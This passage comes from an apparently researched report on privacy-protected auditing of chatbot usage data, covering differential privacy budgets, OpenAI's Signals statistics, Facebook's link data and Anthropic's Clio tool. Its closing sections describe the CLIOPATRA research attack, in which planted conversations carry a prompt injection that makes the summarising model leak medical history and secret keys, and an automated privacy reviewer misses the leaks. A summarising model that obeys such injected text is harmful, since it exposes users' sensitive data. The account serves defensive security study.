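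If the budget runs out halfway, the auditor may know that harmful replies doubled but be unable to find out which update was responsible. The auditor also cannot confirm a surprising answer by repeating the query with new noise. Raising the budget would weaken a promise the company has already made to its users, and data from later months may be of little use for studying a fault the company has since fixed. At that point the auditor probably needs controlled access to the conversations themselves.

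### Who decides how to spend it

Most query systems treat all analysts as a single user. Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, point out that an outside researcher who asks first can then use up the whole privacy budget, leaving none for more trusted analysts. Their system keeps a table of how much each analyst has learned from each part of the data and refuses any question that would exceed the analyst's own limit or the system's total limit.

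Setting a separate privacy limit for each analyst creates another problem, because analysts may share their answers. If a regulator has ε = 0.5 and a university researcher has ε = 0.1, and their answers have independent noise, the total privacy loss can be up to 0.6 when they pool them. Zhang and He avoid this by computing one noisy answer for the regulator and adding more noise to it for the researcher. The researcher's answer then reveals nothing about users beyond what the regulator's does, so the total loss is at most 0.5 even if they pool their answers.

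Refusing a query can also leak information. *Big Bird* (2025) studies advertising companies that query data about web users and share a privacy budget. It shows that a newcomer can learn something about the other companies' queries from whether the system accepts or rejects its own. A user's privacy loss to one company can then exceed that company's limit, by an amount that grows with the number of companies sharing the budget. Auditors who share a budget could have the same problem.

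Someone has to set limits on how the privacy budget is spent. The developer knows the data best, but it could spend the budget on flattering statistics before an auditor arrives, or give the auditor too little to find anything. An auditor can better judge which question matters next, but has little reason to spend sparingly when the privacy lost is users' and not its own. A regulator could weigh users' privacy against the public interest, though it will rarely know in advance what an investigation will need. The regulator should probably set the total budget and reserve some for emergencies, while auditors choose their own questions within their shares. Secured hardware could enforce the limits. The developer should also publish how much of the budget each release has used, including its own releases.

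Such a ledger would still be incomplete. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy does not protect against what other releases from the same data reveal. For example, OpenAI's de-identified logs for the publishers' lawyers have no ε to subtract from a budget.

### Reusing answers and drawing fresh samples

Post-processing uses no privacy budget, so an answer released to one auditor can be shared with every other auditor without using more of the budget. If a company publishes a table of users by age band and country at ε = 1, anyone can combine its cells in as many ways as they like. But the errors in the cells add up, so a total of 100 cells would usually be within about 28 of the truth, compared with 3 for a direct count at the same ε.

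Several systems try to save more of the privacy budget by reusing old answers to related questions. *Turbo* (2023) treats the budget as a resource to conserve, much as operating systems treat processor time. *Cache Me If You Can* (2022) describes a system that uses as little of the budget as it can to reach the accuracy an analyst wants, drawing on stored answers where possible. An expert could save about as much by planning all the questions in advance, but auditors can seldom do that because each question depends on the last answer.

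Reusing past answers works best for counts. Suppose an auditor asks which versions of a model gave harmful replies to more than 1,000 users, and then asks which did so to more than 2,000. The stored answer is a list of version names, so the system can't simply check it against the new threshold. *ReBound* (2026) describes this problem and sets out to design a store of past answers that covers such questions.

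An auditor could also ask each question about a different group of users. Suppose ten million users include 1,000 who discussed suicide, and the company divides everyone at random into ten equal groups. The auditor can ask ten questions at ε = 1, each about a different group, and parallel composition keeps every user's total at 1. But the auditor must multiply each answer by ten to estimate the figure for all users, which turns an error of 3 into an error of 30. Asking all ten questions about all users at ε = 0.1 each gives the same error. Splitting the users also adds a chance error of about 190, because the groups won't contain equal numbers of people who discussed suicide. Splitting therefore makes sense mainly when reading the conversations is expensive. People who have never been in the data before, however, start with a full privacy budget.

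Sampling reduces the privacy loss if nobody knows who is in the sample. Using a randomly chosen fraction η of the records lowers ε to ln(1 + η(e^ε − 1)). Desfontaines found that a paper on sharing smart-meter data had instead multiplied its ε of 6.8 by the fraction sampled, 0.124, and reported about 0.84 rather than the correct 4.72.

### How organisations choose ε

In *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan reported that practitioners had no clear consensus on how to choose ε, and proposed a public registry where they could compare choices. Desfontaines began a list of his own, from which these examples come:

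| Release | ε | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's US broadband coverage | 0.2 | User |
| Wikipedia page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | User and day |
| Google's pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | User and day |
| Israel's 2014 birth records (synthetic) | 9.98 | Single birth |
| LinkedIn's queries for marketers | 34.9 | User, month and analyst |

He warns against using the list to rank organisations. Google's 2.64 per day, for example, adds up to 79 over 30 days under basic composition, which is more than LinkedIn's figure for one analyst.

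People do use such lists to choose ε, however. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, write that the few published values are becoming de facto benchmarks for engineers. They describe a registry with over 30 entries and a plan for NIST to host it. Harvard's engineering school says that the organisations behind the entries, which include Apple, Microsoft and Korea's statistics office, reported their own deployments. A registry makes it harder for an organisation to advertise a small ε without revealing that its privacy unit is weak. But the fact that other organisations chose a value is poor evidence that it protected anybody.

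Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* that reporting a single pair of ε and δ, as machine-learning researchers do, gives an incomplete picture of the guarantee, because the same procedure satisfies many pairs. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee can be stated as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A company could advertise the smaller ε and put the much larger δ in a footnote. Gomez and colleagues recommend Gaussian differential privacy, a variant that describes the guarantee with one number.

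NIST has come closest to recommending a value for ε. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais wrote that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They said many deployments use values up to 20, but the larger ones do not always protect people in practice. They called the choice of ε an open question. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version in March 2025. That version warns about large values, such as those above 10, and about guarantees that protect only single events, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a guide from the compliance company Captain Compliance.

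European developers also need to know whether a release is anonymous, because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB's draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the draft does not tell developers when to use differential privacy. However, one of the draft's tests is very similar to differential privacy. To check whether an inference about a person depends on their data, the EDPB suggests producing the release again without their records and seeing whether the inference still works. A small ε should help a developer pass this test, since it limits how much any inference can depend on one record. But the EDPB would remove all the data relating to the person, including what other people typed, so a user-level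 guarantee would not be enough to show that the release passes the test for the manager.

The EDPB also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Facebook added noise to its data on shared web links to protect individual actions, and chose the amount so that 99% of users have ε = 0.41 or less for each type of action. The most active 1% have weaker protection, so to meet the EDPB's test Facebook would have to show separately that the chance of identifying them is insignificant.

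## Publishing counts: the ChatGPT usage statistics

Counts lose less accuracy under differential privacy than almost anything else a company could publish. OpenAI has published them since February 2026 in OpenAI Signals, a collection of statistics on how people use ChatGPT. It promised quarterly updates for policymakers, teachers and others who had been relying on anecdotes (OpenAI, 2026). In the latest edition, writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The noise added for privacy has practically no effect on a change of that size, though it could matter for the rare events that safety researchers study.

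### From messages to percentages

For version 1.0, which covers July 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI drew 100,000 messages at random from each month. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, software removed personal information from the text and separated it from the user's account. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled each message by topic, whether it concerned work, and other characteristics, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and no researcher read the text.

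OpenAI then counted the labelled messages in 24 ways, such as by topic or by age group. It gave each message a weight of up to 1.5, because its logging systems had kept a larger share of messages at some times than at others. It added Gaussian noise to the counts, divided them to get shares, and rounded the shares to three decimal places. For example, to find the share of messages from people with typically masculine names, it added noise to the masculine and feminine counts separately, then divided the noisy masculine count by the sum of the two noisy counts. The division and rounding are post-processing, so they use no privacy budget.

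OpenAI promises ε = 2 and δ = 1/N for each message, where N is the number of messages sent in the period, so someone who writes to ChatGPT every day has much weaker protection for all their messages taken together.

### Calculating the noise

A message falls into only one cell of each table, since nobody is in two age groups at once. OpenAI assumes that one message can affect at most 21 of the 24 tables, because some cover only India and others only the United States. (By its own list the maximum seems to be 20, so 21 is slightly cautious.) With a weight of 1.5 in every cell, the sensitivity for Gaussian noise is

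Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = 1.5 × √21 ≈ 6.87.

OpenAI then needs the smallest standard deviation, σ, that meets the guarantee. The simplest formula for Gaussian noise holds only for ε up to 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved an exact condition for any ε. Noise with standard deviation σ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

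where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below t. The left side shrinks as σ grows, so a computer can find the smallest σ by trial and error.

OpenAI doesn't put ε = 2 directly into this condition, because it counts only a sample. Most messages are not in the sample, and removing one of those changes nothing. This effect is called amplification by sampling. If the sample contains a fraction s of all messages, OpenAI can calibrate the noise with the weaker values

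ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s,

and still promise ε and δ for a message drawn from the whole month.

OpenAI's description gives these formulas but not s or σ. If users sent 75 billion messages a month, or 2.5 billion a day, the sample of 100,000 would contain one message in 750,000, and the formulas would give ε′ ≈ 15.4 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵. With those values, Balle and Wang's condition gives σ ≈ 2.4, so OpenAI would add noise of two or three messages to each cell. The result depends little on the assumed volume, since a tenth as many messages would raise σ only to 2.8.

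Without amplification, σ would be about 22, which would still be small for most of the published figures. If 30% of messages concern practical guidance, random sampling alone gives the count in the sample a standard deviation of about 145. Sampling error is larger than the noise of 2.4 in any cell with more than about six messages. Rounding to three decimals can also change a share of the full sample by the equivalent of up to 50 messages.

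### Keeping the sample secret

An ε′ of 15.4 allows one message to change the probability of a result by a factor of almost five million. The guarantee is much stronger than this suggests, but only because nobody outside OpenAI knows which messages it sampled. The noise would provide little protection against an observer who knew every other message in the sample and was trying to tell whether one particular message was also in it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that observer could detect the message up to 69% of the time.

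Most of the formal privacy protection for the published tables depends on keeping secret which messages OpenAI sampled. Ordinary users can't tell whether their messages were included, but an auditor checking OpenAI's labels might ask for the 100,000 messages behind the tables. Handing them over would expose their text and reveal which messages were sampled. The auditor could check the labels on a separate sample instead.

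The classifier reads up to ten earlier messages, so one message can change the labels of the next ten as well as its own. OpenAI's calculation also seems to leave this out and counts only the cells that the message itself falls into. The sample is about eleven times as likely to include at least one of those eleven messages as to include a given one, and allowing for that in the sampling formula raises ε from 2 to about 4.3. The true value could be somewhat higher than that, since changing a label takes a message out of one cell and adds it to another.

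This would halve the advertised strength of the guarantee, though it is hard to imagine anyone exploiting it. Readers can find the issue only because OpenAI published the method in detail.

### Version 3.0

OpenAI changed the method in October 2026. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the monthly sample grew from 300,000 messages in the previous version to 1,000,000. The new version uses ε = 1 for July to September 2026 and a looser value for earlier months. It also omits any cell with 100 or fewer weighted messages.

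The smaller ε adds noise, but the larger sample more than makes up for it. If the sensitivity is still 6.87 and δ is still 1/N, the noise rises from about 2.4 messages to a little over three, but the sample is ten times as large, so the noise relative to the sample falls by a factor of about seven. The sensitivity has probably grown, though, because the number of data files has risen from 16 to 24.

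The new version also recalculates the statistics for earlier months from a new sample, so a message sent in 2025 could have affected both version 1.0 (ε = 2) and version 3.0 (ε above 1). Under basic composition, its total ε would be above 3. The higher ε for earlier months may already account for the first release, but a user would need a running record of ε across releases to know.

Dividing even a large sample into many categories leaves few messages in each. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, or about 16,000 combinations. Roughly 322,000 of the million messages in September's sample concerned work, which would be about 20 per combination if they were spread evenly. OpenAI would have to combine several months or leave most combinations blank. The noise would still be smaller than the sampling error, but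 a count of 20 is too uncertain to support many conclusions about a country.

### Counting rare and harmful behaviour

A public-health researcher can't use Signals to find out how often users discuss suicide, because none of OpenAI's 23 topic labels covers self-harm. Such messages probably fall under "relationships and personal reflection".

In October 2025, OpenAI separately estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users then, so these were roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

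The table shows how well a sample like version 1.0's could measure those shares, as well as the shares of a more common behaviour and a very rare one. About 95% of errors would fall within the ranges shown.

| Share of messages | Messages a month | Expected in a sample of 100,000 | Sampling error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 112.5 million | 150 | ±24 | ±5 |
| 0.05% (suicidal thoughts or intent) | 37.5 million | 50 | ±14 | ±5 |
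| 0.01% (psychosis or mania) | 7.5 million | 10 | ±6 | ±5 |
| One in a million | 75,000 | 0.1 | usually no messages at all | ±5 |

A behaviour in 0.15% of messages is easy to measure, although rounding the proportion to three decimal places would change it to 0.1% or 0.2%. A behaviour in one message per million occurs 75,000 times a month, but nine samples out of ten would contain no example of it, so removing the noise would not help. Version 3.0's sample would contain one example on average, and the rule about cells of 100 or fewer would hide it. That rule hides anything rarer than about one message in 10,000, so the figure for psychosis or mania would be at about that threshold.

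If OpenAI counted every message instead of a sample, it would have to add the larger noise of about 22. The count of 75,000 would still usually be correct to within 0.1%. The company can therefore measure very rare behaviour across the whole service with differential privacy, as long as it looks at all its data. Labelling 75 billion messages with a language model would be expensive, but a cheap filter could first select the messages worth labelling. The count would then leave out any relevant messages the filter didn't catch.

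OpenAI could add safety categories to Signals with little extra noise. One more table would raise the sensitivity from 1.5 × √21 to 1.5 × √22, so every table would need about 2% more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. A separate count of users would also need little noise. If OpenAI had used Laplace noise with a user-level ε of 1 to publish its count of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning, the noise would usually have changed the 1.2 million figure by no more than three.

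Classifier errors are a much bigger problem. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 50 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and 100 false alarms, so the published rate would be three times the true rate. For the one-in-a-million behaviour, there would be 75 million false alarms and only 75,000 real cases. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in measurement can greatly alter its mental-health figures because these conversations are so rare.

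OpenAI tested its Signals classifiers against human judgements on WildChat conversations. A similar test for a safety category would need many examples of the behaviour, which a small public dataset may not contain. An auditor could instead have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages under controlled access, then use the error rates to correct the published count.

The choice of whom to count can also distort a safety statistic. Signals excludes anyone with a declared age under 18, people who opted out of having their chats used for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions seem reasonable for economic statistics, but for safety they remove teenagers and many of the users OpenAI caught misusing the product. People may also be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than one about a recipe. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026)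 says the figures also leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so they can't show how often an agent damaged somebody's files.

### Categories that nobody listed in advance

OpenAI could choose its seven broad topics before looking at any messages. Safety researchers often can't choose their categories in advance, because they may want to know which drugs users ask about, which websites a model invents, or which phrases people use to get around safeguards. The list has to come from the conversations, and an entry can expose someone even if its count is very noisy. If only one person asked about an experimental drug, a table that includes the drug reveals that this person's messages were in the data.

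Partition selection means using differential privacy to decide which categories to publish. In the simplest version, the company counts the users in each category, with each user counted in only one. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count and publishes a category only if its noisy count is above a threshold, T.

The threshold has to be high enough that a category with a single user almost never appears. Its true count is 1, so it appears only if the noise is above T − 1, which has probability ½ · e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

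T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold T is about 14 users, which is very low for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A category with 20 users would almost always appear, while one with eight would appear about once in 900 attempts.

The threshold rises quickly if each user can appear in several categories. With up to ten categories per user, the noise has to be ten times as large and the categories have to share δ, which raises the threshold to about 155. A company can keep the threshold low by counting only one category per user, but then it misses most of what people with varied problems asked about.

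Version 3.0's cutoff of 100 resembles partition selection, but it gives the same protection only if OpenAI compares the noisy count with 100. If it used the true count, one message could raise a cell from 100 to 101 and change it from certain to be omitted to certain to appear, which no finite ε allows. Version 1.0, which merged rare work activities into an "other" category, could have the same problem if OpenAI used exact counts to decide which ones were rare.

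Partition selection omits categories with few users, which is a drawback for safety work because new problems start small. If six people have found a way to make a model give instructions for a poison, their method will almost certainly be missing from the table. An auditor who sees no entry can conclude only that few users tried it, and even six may be too many. Finding their conversations requires internal monitoring or controlled access.

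### Facebook's data on shared links

Facebook faced the same problem of unlisted categories when it gave researchers data on web links. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, the company agreed in 2018 to support independent research on elections and misinformation. It worked with Social Science One, an academic body led by Gary King and Nathaniel Persily. Researchers did not receive the main dataset until February 2020.

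The Facebook dataset covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers. A link qualified if people had shared it publicly more than about 100 times, and Facebook added noise to that count before applying the cutoff. For each link, researchers could see roughly how many people had viewed, clicked, liked or shared it, by country, month, age group and gender, and for Americans also by political leaning.

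Facebook added Gaussian noise to each of these counts and set the amount separately for each type of action. Views needed far more noise than shares, because an active user scrolls past many more links than they share.

Signals has thousands of messages in most of its main categories, but most of Facebook's cells were nearly empty. If people shared a link 300 times over three months, dividing those shares among six age groups, two genders and several countries leaves only a few in a typical cell and none in many others. The noise can then easily exceed the true count, so some published counts are negative.

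In December 2019, before the release, Social Science One's own European advisers complained publicly that Facebook had not given academics adequate access. Simon Hegelich, a political scientist whose group had won access through the programme, argued in *Nature* in 2020 that Facebook needed to share more. Part of the difficulty was that research on disinformation often starts with particular accounts and how they coordinate, which counts of anonymous users can't show, however little noise they contain.

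For researchers who did want statistical patterns, Georgina Evans and King developed ways to correct for the noise. An uncorrected analysis can be wrong even with millions of links. Suppose a researcher uses the number of times people saw a link to predict some outcome. If the true numbers have variance V and the noise has variance σ², the estimated slope shrinks, on average, to

V/(V + σ²)

of its true value. If the noise varies as much as the real numbers do, the relationship looks half as strong as it is. With several variables, the noise can make a relationship look too strong or even reverse its direction.

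Social scientists usually don't know how large the measurement error in their data is. Facebook disclosed the noise variance, so a researcher can subtract σ² from the observed variance to recover V and then scale the slope back up. Evans and King developed corrections of this kind that run quickly on very large datasets. The corrected estimates have larger standard errors, so a researcher may need more links to detect the same effect.

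The same ratio helps with individual cells. Balle and Wang show that if the true values follow a bell curve around zero with variance V, the best estimate of each one is the noisy value multiplied by V/(V + σ²). This pulls unreliable numbers towards zero and uses no privacy budget, since it is post-processing. It improves accuracy on average but could hide a link that really is unusual, which may be the one a safety researcher most wants to find.

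These corrections require the variance of the noise, so OpenAI should publish σ for each version of Signals. This would not weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds even if attackers know how the mechanism works.

No correction could fix the most serious fault in Facebook's data. In 2021, after researchers had been using the dataset for more than a year, the company admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it could not determine. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook published on its most widely viewed content.

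## Summaries of conversations protected by layers of filters

A table of counts covers only the categories someone chose in advance. To find unexpected uses of a chatbot, a company can have a language model read the conversations and describe in plain English what groups of them have in common. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced a tool for this in December 2024 as Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. The tool protects users by combining redaction, clustering, minimum group sizes and automated review, but these layered filters come with no formal privacy guarantee.

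### From a conversation to a published description

Suppose a woman pastes her sister's diagnosis into Claude and asks what it means. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes what would happen if the tool sampled her conversation.

An analyst first writes a question, such as what task the user wants done. A small, cheap version of Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, with instructions to leave out private information. The woman's conversation might become "the user asked for an explanation of a relative's test results". Analysts can ask several questions at once, and an ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many messages the conversation contains.

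The tool then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into clusters, sometimes thousands of them. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit anything private. Finally, a model scores each description from 1 to 5 for privacy. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow down who the person is to a few thousand people, and the tool removes anything that scores below 3. Analysts see the remaining titles and descriptions, along with the size of each cluster, but no conversations.

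Tamkin and colleagues measured how often private information appeared at each stage for 5,000 conversations. They found it in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the one-sentence answers and none of the cluster descriptions.

The researchers made these measurements with an automated reviewer of the same kind as the one in the last step. They tested it on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details. It classified 98% of the descriptions correctly. This is good evidence that the reviewer notices conspicuous details, but little evidence about whether it notices combinations of ordinary details, like those that identified people in Wen and Li's redacted interviews.

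The descriptions seem fairly accurate, at least for topics. The researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, and the tool put 94% of them in the right broad category. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. They think this was partly because Claude tended not to write convincing examples. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

### Why the designers did not use differential privacy

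Tamkin and colleagues say it is difficult to apply differential privacy to the tool because it produces rich text. They don't explain why rich text makes this difficult, but the reason follows from the definition of differential privacy. One user can change a count by 1, so a company knows how much noise to add. A sentence has no equivalent number, and there is no obvious way to add a little noise to it. If the woman's chat is the only one in its cluster to name a rare disease and the model includes that disease in the description, her data has made a practically impossible output likely. A language model makes random choices when it writes, but nobody has shown that those choices keep this change in probability within any useful ε.

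The earlier steps also cause problems. One extra conversation can move the boundary between two clusters and so change both descriptions. The minimum cluster size is an exact threshold, so it rules out a differential privacy guarantee, just as a cutoff on true counts does.

The designers relied on what they call defence in depth. They expect that when one layer fails, another will usually catch the mistake, though they acknowledge that failures could be correlated. Correlation seems a real concern when versions of the same model both write and review the summaries. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* objects that such protections are heuristic and may stop working as models change.

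### What safety staff see

When Anthropic uses the tool to look for misuse, it skips some of the filters, including the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy review, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case the tool grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and banned them.

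Safety staff also used the clusters to find mistakes in Anthropic's automatic misuse detectors. The detectors often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

These results suggest that clustering suits safety problems involving many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare problems, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Sampling also makes rare problems harder to detect. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). A plain random sample of that size would contain at most about five such requests.

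### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with three outside groups that wanted to study Claude users. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab asked how people divide work with Claude, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab asked how people feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked how much time Claude saves programmers. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and the researchers did not see any of them.

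Stanford's results contradict earlier research suggesting that people keep important work for themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that 56% of the conversations whose stakes could be assessed were at least "consequential", which Anthropic's summary defines as work that affected other people or was hard to undo. Researchers can answer this sort of question well only with a company's own logs. But the 56% depends on Claude's judgement of the stakes of each conversation, and the 2024 accuracy tests covered only topics.

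*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran the studies. Each group submitted its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the tool could use. The researchers tested and revised the questions using WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then approved the final version before the tool processed any Claude conversations.

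Staff then read every cluster description before sending the results to the researchers. They removed or redacted 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. Those clusters held between 3% and 4.3% of each study's conversations. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, the company's confidential information, research accuracy, and anything that could help people break its rules. Researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

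Anthropic shared most of the clusters about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Withholding them is probably sensible for a public release, but an outside safety researcher would learn that people attempted something prohibited without learning which safeguard failed.

### Categories that nobody can check

Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because staff strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading descriptions. They could not check this in the usual way, by reading a few conversations from each cluster, and Anthropic says this is why such errors are "hard to catch".

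Anthropic's own researchers deal with the problem by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review before sharing each new set of results. They could read the conversations in WildChat, but those contain more casual and creative requests than Claude receives. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

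In an invented example from the appendix, a researcher asks about each user's attitude towards running. Claude will find an attitude in every conversation, and may conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down. Similarly, if the researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in all of them, including the large majority that may be ordinary.

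The tool's instructions slightly favour cluster descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour. This helps staff find real problems, but it also leads Claude to exaggerate minor ones, so that agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data will divide it differently. About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster.

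Anthropic therefore warns researchers against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead. An auditor could use the clusters to discover a category, then count it with a fixed-answer question. The count could be differentially private even if the discovery method was not, but the category's name would still come from the unprotected step.

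Anthropic calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive. It hasn't published what staff time cost, but that was probably far more than the cost of computing. At 2024 prices, running one open-ended question over 250,000 conversations would cost about $120. Staff had to help design three studies, approve them, read every cluster and check the write-ups, and the results came out six months after the partnerships began. An auditor investigating a current fault would struggle with such a delay.

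### Anthropic's threat model and the audit

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic wrote a threat model, which states which attackers a system must resist and what would count as a failure. The appendix contains an updated version. The attacker is a competent outsider who wants to identify somebody from the published data. Anthropic assumes that this person knows how the tool works, has seen the researchers' questions, can use the best AI models and will search any publicly available information.

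Four outcomes count as privacy harms: the attacker shows that a particular person used Claude to discuss something, learns a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learns a sensitive fact about a small group (such as one local congregation), or connects a company to its unannounced plans. The attacker can cause harm without narrowing a cluster to one person. Narrowing a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people would be much more serious than doing the same for a cluster about swimming.

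This account of the risks is more careful than most companies publish, and it includes risks to organisations, which a user-level ε would not protect. But it assumes the attacker knows only public information, so unlike differential privacy, it does not cover attacks by a user's relatives or colleagues, who may know more.

Anthropic also considers combining several studies an ineffective way to identify people, because each study draws a new random sample from its own period. It uses no equivalent of a privacy budget, but says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed the same users over time.

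The company gave the threat model and the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available if needed, to try to identify users or break the threat model in some other way, but it could do neither.

The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Many unrelated people had used the same software with Claude, and the cluster's description repeated phrases distinctive to the project. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm, because knowing the project did not identify anyone who used it. That seems right for popular software, but the link shows that distinctive wording from conversations can pass through every layer, including the staff review. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, change how the tool writes descriptions, and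 try the lab's method itself on future releases.

### An attack with planted conversations

The Imperial researchers examined a finished set of clusters. An attacker who can talk to Claude may also be able to influence which clusters appear and what their descriptions contain. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of the tool built from its published instructions.

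The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn what disease the person has. The attacker plants conversations that mention those facts, so that the clustering algorithm is likely to group them with the target's conversation. The planted text also contains a prompt injection, which is text that a language model mistakes for instructions. The injection leads the summarising model to include medical history from the cluster in its description. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for one that matches the target.

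The attack exploits the exact threshold. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. The cluster survives if the target's conversation joins them and disappears otherwise. The minimum size is supposed to hide each person among many others, but the target is the only real person in this cluster.

For ethical reasons, the researchers used invented targets. A language model wrote 100 medical chats based on artificial patient records covering 47 diseases, and the researchers mixed them with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. They ran the tool with models from four families. As a baseline, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guess each disease from the patient's age, gender and symptom alone, and it was right 22% of the time.

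| Models running the tool | Planted chats grouped with the target | Correct, always guessing | Targets answered when allowed to abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

In the third column, a language model read the descriptions and guessed whenever they did not help, so some of its correct answers were luck. A simpler method, which searched for matching words and used the baseline guess when it found none, was right 34% of the time with Claude running the tool and 71% with Qwen. The last two columns are more worrying because they describe an attacker who answers only when a matching description names a disease. With Claude, this attacker named the diseases of 17 people out of 100 and made no mistakes. Guessing from the known facts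 would have been right for about four of those 17.

The paper's headline figure of up to 65% comes from Qwen. The 17% is a better guide to Anthropic's tool, which runs on Claude and uses instructions its designers wrote for Claude. But the 17% may be somewhat out of date, since the small model that wrote the first summaries was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024.

The researchers also tested the attack outside medicine. They wrote 100 requests for software, each containing a company's name and a secret access key, and the attacker recovered 56 of the keys. The requests included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly as written, which must have helped the attacker. The other 44 attempts failed because the first summary had left the key out.

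### What the automated reviewer missed

Annamalai and colleagues tested the final privacy review separately, using targets with at least five symptoms, all of which the attacker knew. Across the four model families, the attack produced 163 cluster descriptions from which it could confidently extract the disease. The reviewer did not flag any of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half of them the highest possible score. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model made no difference.

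The reviewer's explanations help reconcile this with its 98% accuracy in 2024. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common demographic facts, and that the symptoms were generic, all of which was true. A chance reader could not identify a man of a certain age with a history of meningitis from such a description, but someone who already knows whom they are looking for could learn a great deal from it.

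The 163 descriptions were leaks by the standard of Anthropic's threat model, which counts learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person as a harm "even where the data never states it directly". The reviewer may not have been meant to catch such cases, since its instructions concentrate on names, places and other identifying details.

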